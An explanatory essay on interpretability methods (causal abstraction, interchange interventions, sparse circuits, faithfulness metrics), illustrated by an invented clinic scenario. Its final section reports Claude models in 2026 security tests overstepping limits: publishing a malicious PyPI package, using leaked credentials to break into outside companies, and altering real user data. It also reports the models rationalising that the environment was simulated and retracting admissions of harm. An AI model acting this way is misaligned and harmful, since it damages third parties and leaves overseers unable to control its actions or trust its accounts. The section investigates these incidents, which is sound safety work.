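All these studies began with a trained model and tried to work out its algorithm. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, started from a known algorithm and tested whether a transformer had learned it. The task is to add 1 to a binary number, which requires three operations for each digit:

1. Retrieve the digit from the input.
2. Check whether all the digits to its right are 1.
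3. Flip the digit if they are, and leave it unchanged otherwise.

In 1011, for instance, the second digit is 0 and both digits to its right are 1, so the second digit becomes 1. The full result is 1100. The second operation resembles the warfarin check because it computes a condition that determines what happens to the output.

For each operation, software searched for a direction in the activations that encoded the result. Lu and colleagues then ran the network on two numbers and replaced the component of an activation along that direction in one run with the component from the other. For example, the second digit of 1010 should stay 0 because the last digit is 0, but inserting the "all 1" value from the run on 1011 should change that digit to 1 in the output. Interchange accuracy is the share of such replacements that produce the output the algorithm predicts, and guessing would give 50%.

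The experiment used a two-layer transformer with 403,840 parameters. On 16-digit numbers, interchange accuracy was 98% for the retrieved digit, 96% for the check and 97% for the output. Each value was clearest where predicted, with the digit after attention in the first layer, the check after the first MLP block and the output after the second. The output result is the least informative, because replacing the value after the last layer nearly copies the answer.

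As the previous section described, searching for a direction that produces the desired change can yield a patch that activates a path the network does not normally use. Lu and colleagues addressed this risk partly by testing each direction on new pairs and repeating the search under conditions where it should fail. When they replaced the final operation with a wrong one, interchange accuracy for the output fell to 52% or 54%. On an untrained network, interchange accuracy was 50% or 51% for all three values.

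Linear probes decoded all three values with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave an interchange accuracy of only 68% to 82%. This is another case in which an accurate probe gave a poor direction for an intervention.

The structure also appeared well after the network had learned its training examples. On 16-digit numbers, the network got every training example right by about step 1,800, but interchange accuracy stayed at chance until about step 12,500. It passed 95% by around step 18,600, when the network also became accurate on new numbers. So for thousands of steps, the network answered familiar inputs correctly without the prescribed check. The clinic could write down an algorithm for the warfarin rule and test its model the same way, but a large model may have learned something that no short algorithm describes.

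### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by keeping most of a model's weights at zero throughout training, so that each component connected to only a few others. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

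For each task, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well, replacing each deleted activation with its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the type from the second. This resembles a check that starts at the opening mark and finishes when the model produces the closing one. A separate circuit for tracking a variable's type also stores information early. When the model processes "current = set()", it copies the variable's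 name to the "set()" token, so a later head can look up the name and retrieve its type.

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. They predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close too many. Both predictions were correct. Long lists also caused the error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correct predictions about unfamiliar inputs are stronger evidence for a circuit than a good fit to the examples used to find it.

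*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but it is still difficult to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

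They also tried to study an ordinary transformer, a small one with four layers, by training a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translated activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's probability of writing the other kind of mark rose sharply. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. The clinic could in principle train a sparse model on its medication rules and couple it to the model it uses, but these results are preliminary and come from much smaller models.

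### How many runs can circuit analysis explain?

Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said at the time that understanding one graph took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas a patient's record may contain thousands. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and spent roughly a researcher-day on each.

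The success rates for the other circuits cannot be compared directly with that quarter, which is the share of ordinary prompts that researchers could explain. Sharma and colleagues' 86.3% is the share of patched prompts on which the model chose the predicted item, and the 94% in *A Implies B* is the share of a score difference that 13 heads preserved. Sharma, Lee, Bertolazzi and their colleagues also measured their main effects on cases that the model normally gets right. If the clinic's model had instead recommended ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin, a circuit found in successful runs would show where the check normally happens but might not explain the failure.

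Attribution graphs describe a single run, while most of the other circuits describe what a model does on average over similar prompts. The clinic's investigator could combine the two approaches by using test records to find a few heads that usually carry the warfarin entry to the advice, then patching those heads in a replay of the disputed run. This takes far less work than explaining the whole run, but it can miss a route the model used only for this record.

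## Whether another explanation would fit equally well

Suppose the clinic's investigator finds a few attention heads that carry information from the warfarin entry to the advice, and patching them reverses the advice. The explanation that they carry "the patient takes warfarin" fits this result, but so does "the patient takes a blood thinner". Researchers compare such explanations by writing each one as a short algorithm and testing whether interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

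### Matching an algorithm to a network

An algorithm that passes every such test is a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this relation through an alignment, which gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and a mapping from their values to a value of the variable. Activations outside these groups play no part in the explanation. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

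The usual test is the interchange intervention, which has four steps:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value it has for the source.
3. Run the network on the base, but replace the matching activations with those from the source.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), called interchange accuracy in the previous section, is the share of these swaps in which the outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

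The number of possible swaps grows quickly. In one example from Geiger and colleagues, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes to choose from, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs and 81² = 6,561 ways to swap one variable. Swapping two variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. Language models accept far too many inputs to test every swap, so researchers test a sample, and the choice of sample can determine which explanations pass.

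### The warfarin rule against a rule about age

As an illustration, two algorithms each have a single variable, *c*. In the warfarin rule, *c* = 1 if the record lists warfarin. In the age rule, *c* = 1 if the patient is over 65. Both advise against ibuprofen when *c* = 1. The investigator matches *c* to the same activation for both. Suppose this activation actually encodes whether the record lists warfarin, and the advice depends on nothing else. The table shows what happens after a swap, for any base record.

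| Source record | Warfarin rule predicts | Age rule predicts | Network's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 78, warfarin | Avoid | Avoid | Avoid |
| Aged 35, vitamin | Take | Take | Take |
| Aged 35, warfarin | Avoid | Take | Avoid |
| Aged 78, vitamin | Take | Avoid | Take |

If the investigator has only the first two records, there are four combinations of base and source, and both rules have an IIA of 100%. With all four records, the warfarin rule is right in all 16 combinations, and the age rule is right in 8.

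The age rule's score here is the share of source records on which the two rules agree. If 96 of 100 source records come from old patients on warfarin or young patients without it, the age rule scores 96%, although age has no effect on the advice. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats an IIA below 100% as the degree to which an algorithm approximates the network. But an algorithm can score 96% and still be wrong about the patients who matter in a dispute.

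*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a less obvious rival explanation. It reports activations that perfectly matched a variable for lexical entailment, which holds when one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". On closer inspection, the representation broke down into parts that encoded which words were present. A variable for whether two objects were equal did not break down in this way. A variable that seems to mean "this drug interacts with ibuprofen" could, like the entailment variable, turn out to be a set of separate codes for drug names.

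### Four ways to check a price

The same paper introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a variable spread over many activations. It rotates the activation vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

*h′ = R⁻¹[m ∘ R h_source + (1 − m) ∘ R h_base]*

Here *R* is the rotation, *m* is a list of ones and zeros that selects the coordinates to swap, and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Software adjusts *R* to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.

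In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied an extended version of the method that also learns how many coordinates to swap. They used it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, which they prompted to answer yes if an amount lay between two prices and no otherwise. They wrote four algorithms for this rule, all of which always give the right answer, so the model's answers alone could not distinguish between them.

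| What the algorithm's variables represent | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | About 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 70% | About 60% |
| The two prices as a single range | 72% | About 60% |

Alpaca's own accuracy was 85%, so the algorithms that compare the amount with the prices fit about as well as they could. They are also compatible with each other, since the single-variable one leaves the other comparison unspecified. The midpoint and range algorithms fit clearly worse.

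Wu and colleagues then tested whether the alignments still worked in new conditions. One learned for prices from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 95% on prices from $2.51 to $5.51. Another scored 83% when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The search also found alignments on an untrained model with the same architecture. These scored up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% in new conditions.

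On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the algorithm with both comparisons still reached an IIA of 71%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism in these cases and narrowly misses the right answer. This result helps with disputes about a failed check, since most of the circuit studies in the previous section tested only correct answers. Wu and colleagues add that even an IIA of 100% would not mean that an algorithm is the only correct one, and that a failed search doesn't prove that the structure is absent.

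### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They chose networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one.

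Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by combining "A or B" with "A and B", or by combining "A but not B" with "B but not A". Theirs had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched for explanations in two ways.

In one study, researchers first looked for circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such labellings on average, for a total of about 45,500. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 alignments.

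Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates.

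Méloux and colleagues accept that these networks are far simpler than a language model, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales has to show why. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons, and the three small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that different analyses of a language model can produce different circuits for the same behaviour, and calls this perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery.

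Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough for those who want a unique one, since a single extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to justify what it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. Uniqueness may also be unattainable. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

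The clinic may be able to establish that the model checked the condition without knowing which explanation is right. If 1,000 explanations fit the evidence, and in all of them the model bases its advice on comparing the patient's warfarin entry with the rule, the investigator can say that it checked the condition. If in one of them the model instead infers from the entry that the patient is frail, the dispute is still open.

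### A mapping that can fit anything

The alignments so far used simple mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the mapping's complexity, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- the activations at every layer determine the whole input
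- some setting of the activations at every layer produces each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task

The injectivity theorem from the section on replay makes plausible the assumption that a transformer's activations determine its input. It also helps explain the result, because a complex enough mapping can then recover the whole input from the activations and calculate any variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, the mapping can convert the new value back into activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The mapping itself then performs the computation that the investigator wanted to find in the network.

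Suppose a model had memorised the right advice for every possible record. The proof implies that some mapping would still align the model perfectly with an algorithm that looks for warfarin and applies the rule. A perfect IIA therefore would not show whether a model applies the rule or has only memorised advice that agrees with it.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments, some on networks that could not do the task. On the task with two pairs, an untrained network reached an IIA of over 80% with their most complex mapping. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about John and Mary in the section on patching. The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but complex mappings aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

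The proof does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a mapping from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore think generalisation should play a crucial role in such analyses.

### What justifies a linear mapping?

One reply is to restrict the mapping to linear functions, such as the rotations Wu and colleagues used, because the proof does not apply to them. But this choice needs a reason, because a different restriction could favour a different explanation.

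The usual reason is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information along directions in their activations, or in flat subspaces made up of several directions. One argument is that the parts of a transformer begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can use information in this form directly. But they also apply non-linear functions, so they could decode other forms. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A linear mapping would miss a drug encoded as in the section on probes, where only the product of two numbers showed whether the record listed warfarin.

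Using causal abstraction to find out how networks encode information is also circular, because the choice of mapping already assumes an answer. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer mapping gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, whereas a linear mapping's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This suggests that the linear mapping reflects something the model learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task.

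I think the restriction is easier to defend for a particular test than in general.

An investigator can fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network, and test it on drug names left out of the fitting. If the mapping scores well on the untrained copy, it is too flexible to be evidence about the trained one. Control tasks for probes use the same reasoning. Passing these tests rules out only one kind of error, because a linear direction can still activate a dormant path, as described in the section on patching.

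### What a faithfulness score depends on

Instead of IIA, circuit studies usually report faithfulness, which they measure by disabling everything outside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind such a score:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons
- whether to disable whole components or single connections
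- what to put in place of the disabled activations
- whether to do this at every token position or only at some
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices of method. When they tested published circuits, seemingly insignificant changes of method had a large effect on the scores. One of these circuits was the one that completes the sentence about John and Mary in GPT-2. Its discoverers had specified it as a set of connections but tested it by disabling whole components. Miller and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score depends on the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

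A circuit's score can depend on what replaces the disabled activations. Investigators often replace a disabled activation with its average over a set of inputs, which removes whatever varies between those inputs but keeps whatever they share. If every record in the set lists warfarin, the averages still carry that information. A circuit that never reads the medication list might then score 95%, but only 30% when the replacements come from a record that lists a vitamin instead (illustrative figures). An investigator who reports the 95% should therefore also say which records produced the averages.

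*MIB* (2025) provides a benchmark that lets researchers compare mechanistic interpretability methods under the same conditions. Its results supported attribution methods, which include the gradient approximations described earlier, but challenged the usefulness of sparse autoencoders for finding known causal variables. A good result on the benchmark is a reason to trust a method, but it doesn't show that the method's explanation of a new run is the only one that fits.

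### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

One way to settle on a single explanation is to choose the smallest circuit that works, but that circuit can be hard to find. A model with 1,000 heads has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of heads, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to try. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham used complexity theory to study whether a cleverer search would help. They found that many versions of the problem are intractable even for simple networks, meaning that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time. They also ruled out several kinds of guaranteed approximation, although some more modest searches remain feasible.

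These results concern the hardest cases, so an approximate method may still work on a particular network, though there is no general guarantee that it will. The clinic also doesn't need to find the smallest circuit. It can test a proposed path on the disputed run with a few passes through the model, and the result is evidence about that path whether or not a smaller circuit exists.

### Proofs instead of samples

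IIA and faithfulness scores normally come from a sample of inputs, so an explanation can fail on an input that nobody tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) replaces the sample with a proof that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. The proofs cover one-layer transformers without MLP blocks, trained to output the largest number in a short list.

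A proof could run the model on every list, but with four places and 64 possible numbers for each, there are already 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists. Understanding how the model works allows a shorter proof. For example, if a head reliably gives the most attention to the largest number, the proof can cover many lists at once. A poor explanation leads to a weaker guarantee, so the gap between the proven and actual accuracy helps measure how well the explanation fits.

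The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is small deviations from the explanation that have no pattern of their own. A proof has to assume the worst case for every deviation, and across many components these worst cases add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The researchers suggest that guarantees about typical cases might avoid this.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proofs in the search for circuits, aiming to guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model over a range of inputs, still agrees when the replacement activations vary, and is minimal. A minimal circuit may not be unique, because a network may contain several circuits that would each fail if any component were removed. A guarantee over a range of inputs would help the clinic only if that range included records like the disputed one.

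### Choosing the rivals before the test

An investigator can exclude the rival explanations that matter to the dispute, though not every possible one. That requires writing the rivals down before running any swaps, because a label that fits is easy to find afterwards. The investigator then chooses source records for which the rivals predict different results. In the table, the base record belongs to a 35-year-old man who takes only a vitamin, and the entries are the advice each explanation predicts after the swap.

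| Source record | Patient takes warfarin | Patient is over 65 | Record contains the word "warfarin" | Patient takes any blood thinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 on Coumadin | Avoid | Take | Take | Avoid |
| Woman of 78 on a vitamin | Take | Avoid | Take | Take |
| Man of 35 whose mother takes warfarin | Take | Take | Avoid | Take |
| Man of 35 on apixaban | Take | Take | Take | Avoid |

Every pair of explanations disagrees on at least one record. The investigator should report the result for each kind of record separately, because an average can hide the one where the explanations disagree. For example, if the model responds to any blood thinner, the warfarin explanation is still right on three of the four records, so its IIA is 75%.

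The record with apixaban also tests how specific the explanation should be. Geiger and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson target, naming crimson as the cause would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. If the model also advises against ibuprofen for patients on apixaban, "takes a blood thinner" is a better description than "takes warfarin". The clinic and the patient could still disagree about whether that counts as applying the clinic's rule, which names only warfarin.

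To connect these tests to the dispute, the investigator should also copy activations from the disputed run into runs on other records and check whether the model then gives the same advice. The investigator should report what kind of mapping they allowed, which layers and positions they searched, how the mapping scored on an untrained network and on new drug names, and which rival explanations they tried, including any that fitted equally well.

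## A real investigation: Claude's unauthorised actions in 2026

The clinic and its patient are invented, but in 2026 Anthropic faced a similar question about its Claude models. In September, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a secret from a target computer in a fictional scenario. The model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

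Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 copied and altered user data at a real company it had mistaken for its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's machine after trying and failing to abandon its task.

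These decisions should have taken into account whether a target was a real system outside the exercise and whether the model was authorised to act on it. Both conditions are harder to study than the warfarin entry because none of the instructions listed the systems in scope. No single line of the input settled either condition, so the models had to work them out from scattered evidence in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 incident less closely than the other three because it found that one later.

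### Four ways of asking afterwards

| Method | What the investigators did | Limits that Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Read the model's written reasoning before each action | Models do not always write down everything they are thinking |
| Follow-up questions | Cut off the transcript at some point, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's answers | The wording of a question affects the answer, and the answers may be biased |
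| Interpretability tools | Decoded activations with natural language autoencoders and the T-lens | The autoencoders can make things up, and the T-lens gives only single-word scores |
| Resampling | Edited the transcript, let the model continue from there many times and counted how often it took the action | The edits may be unrealistic, and earlier harmful actions in the transcript may encourage more |

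Natural language autoencoders are the text decoders described in an earlier section. The T-lens, short for template lens, compares an activation with an average called a template. The template for "perhaps", for example, is the average of the activations just before that word in a large collection of texts. If an activation from the run closely resembles this template, the model was in a state that often precedes "perhaps", even if it wrote something else. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept, but says that both can be hard to interpret.

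In resampling, unlike in a replay, the investigator gives the model the transcript only up to a chosen point, and the model writes a new continuation. If the investigator also edits the transcript before that point, this is the input-edit test from the first section, applied in the middle of a long run. Anthropic sampled either the next action alone or several actions in a row. For the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tools' output.

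Language models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic's researchers could not check every grade by hand, so the researchers have more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. A grader that is slightly too strict will distort both sides of a comparison, whereas a single rate depends directly on how strict the grader is.

### What Mythos 5 wrote about its targets

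Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. At one point it remarked that PyPI's protection against automated registration "smells like the REAL internet". In its next block of reasoning, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then concluded that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. In written form, this reasoning is a check, because it contains the condition, what would follow from it and a result.

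Anthropic tested whether the evidence supported that result. It showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, without the surrounding transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the reasoning from the run itself, Anthropic found only three cases in which the model clearly took new evidence as a sign that it was on the real internet. Anthropic gives this as about 1% of actions, but the run had almost 1,900 actions, so the percentage presumably refers to a smaller set. In 72% of cases the model treated the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

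The model could therefore recognise signs of a real system, and Anthropic concludes that the context of the run biased its reading of them. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias. The separate instances were asked directly, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. It had also read that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. That reason weakened as evidence of the real internet accumulated, but the model hardly reconsidered its conclusion.

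The model answered follow-up questions differently at different points in the run. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, around action 70, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to about 88% of its answers. The figure was down to about 15% by action 250, and fell to almost zero after the software compacted the transcript by replacing earlier text with a summary. It was still almost zero when the model published the package around action 1,400, then rose to about 40% after a second compaction. An investigator who had questioned the model only at the moment of publication would have concluded that it was unaware it might harm anyone.

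The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that no operator would see, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. In another test, after the model had admitted that harm was possible, the investigators asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or limit its actions. It once put the chance that a target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. When two answers contradict each other, at least one must be a poor guide to whatever the model had worked out, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

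### Changing the evidence

Resampling can test whether evidence about the target affected the model's actions as well as its statements. Anthropic went back to two early points in the run, when Mythos 5 was exploring the systems it could reach and when it was about to commit to its plan. Anthropic then added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, or signs that it was simulated.

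At the second point, when the model saw signs of a real internet, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, whichever signs it had seen. At the first point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations, and the added evidence again had no significant effect. The model wrote that the target might be real, so its activations must have carried that information, but the information made no clear difference to what it did.

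The condition may still have had some influence. The added signs mostly led the model to say that the target *might* be real, and it might have stopped only if it was nearly certain. Anthropic tested this by adding a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the condition did affect the decision when the evidence was unambiguous, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested for itself whether the internet was real.

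Another experiment suggests one reason the model carried on. The investigators inserted a user message limiting the task to the systems listed in that message, and varied how many of the model's turns separated it from the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A model could therefore check an action against a rule when the rule is the most recent thing in its input, but fail to do so a few turns later. Where an instruction appears in the transcript matters as much to an investigator as whether it appears.

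### What the activations added

Mythos 5's activations gave weaker evidence. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens showed raised scores for words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control sentences. The model had not written any such words in these sentences. The difference suggests some unexpressed doubt, but a single raised score is very weak evidence of it, because raised scores were also common in the controls.

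The text decoder produced a similar result. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) the decoded text contained a signal that it was real. Anthropic excluded cases where the surrounding text already contained the word "real" or questioned the simulation, because the decoder could have picked up the signal from that text. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the decoded text described a real one.

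As with a probe, interpreting the 19% requires knowing how often the decoder produces a "real" signal when the model has no doubts. The word "real" in the decoder's output might also simply describe a working web page, with no contrast to a simulation. Even a correct reading would not show that the model used this information, and resampling had already shown that openly stated doubts often did not change the model's behaviour.

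The investigators also decoded 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. They looked for signs of rationalisation, such as decoded text describing the model as "building a justification for continuing". They counted a signal as stable if it appeared in at least three of five decodings, with at least ten tokens in each. About 4% of the answers (103) met this threshold.

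Anthropic itself points out a benign reading of these 103 cases. The model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and it probably would have continued its task afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may describe only the text it was writing, not its motive. The same problem would arise at the clinic if a decoder described the model as "justifying advice against ibuprofen" while it wrote its reasons for that advice. The description would fit whether those reasons had produced the advice or the model had made them up afterwards.

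The internal research model's answers allow a comparison that is closer to a control. The model was asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 contained a stable rationalisation signal. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model stated that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes a purely random error less likely, but it does not exclude the benign reading, because an answer in which the model stops would not be expected to include an argument for continuing.

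### A correct decision that rarely repeated

The research model also spent about 50,000 tokens considering and testing whether its internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. In its original reasoning, the model judged 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while a separate instance judged 66% of the same evidence that way. When Anthropic resampled this deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

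Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. When the investigators resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so its check was less reliable than the transcript alone might suggest. It never stopped when they replaced the real company name with a fictitious one. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and it stopped in 14% of continuations when they used a neutral opening instead.

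The condition therefore had an effect, though an unreliable one, since stopping was possible with the real name but not with the invented one. Resampling measures how often the model would stop from that point, so the low rate does not mean that the stop recorded in this run's transcript was unrelated to the name. Anthropic also notes that small chances may add up. Ten independent opportunities to stop, each with a probability of 5.5%, would give a total chance of about 43%. But if the decisions depend strongly on one another, a model that fails to stop once may keep failing. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

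### Did Opus 4.7 check that it was authorised?

Opus 4.7 identified its target as real, not a simulation. After failing to find the flag on the intended system, it discovered the similarly named company and wrote that this was a real website with real users. When asked at different points during the attack, it said in 89% of answers that it was dealing with a real company. According to Anthropic, it failed to check whether it had permission.

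The evidence comes from Claude's written reasoning, its answers and resampling. In the original run, Claude repeatedly reasoned that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the company's name matched. It did not address whether it had permission. When Anthropic resampled key moments, Claude questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of continuations.

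In follow-up answers, Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it was authorised and otherwise that it was unsure. Asked a more open question, it gave average probabilities of 47% that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that the target had been built for the exercise and 25% that the target was an unrelated company. But when the investigators asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not.

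Anthropic then added information to the transcript and measured how the model continued.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass access controls or scanned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the system stating that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
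| A user message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made no difference, which is unsurprising because it only added evidence that the company was real, and the model had already accepted that. Information about authorisation sharply reduced the attacks. Opus 4.7 could therefore take authorisation into account when the input mentioned it, but almost never raised it unprompted. The clinic equivalent would be a model that avoids ibuprofen when a pharmacist mentions warfarin but doesn't look at the medication list itself.

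One could also say that Opus 4.7 did check authorisation, but badly. It took the company's name and presence on the network as reasons to think the company was in scope, but these did not establish authorisation. The 1.5% figure also counts only doubts that the model wrote down, and a check inside a forward pass might leave no such text. Anthropic's claim is best read as meaning that nothing in the reasoning shows the model looking for an actual grant of permission, and that its behaviour changed when somebody supplied the missing information.

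### Why Anthropic withdrew its July claim

The assessment corrected an earlier one from 30 July, in which Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as quoted by Forkast. A harness is the software that runs a model and its tools. According to that earlier account, Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The main evidence for this belief was that Claude had regularly said so in its chain of thought.

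The LessWrong post *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* disagreed, arguing that the models had probably rationalised to an unreasonable degree in all three incidents disclosed by then. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions among the causes, alongside the failure of operational security.

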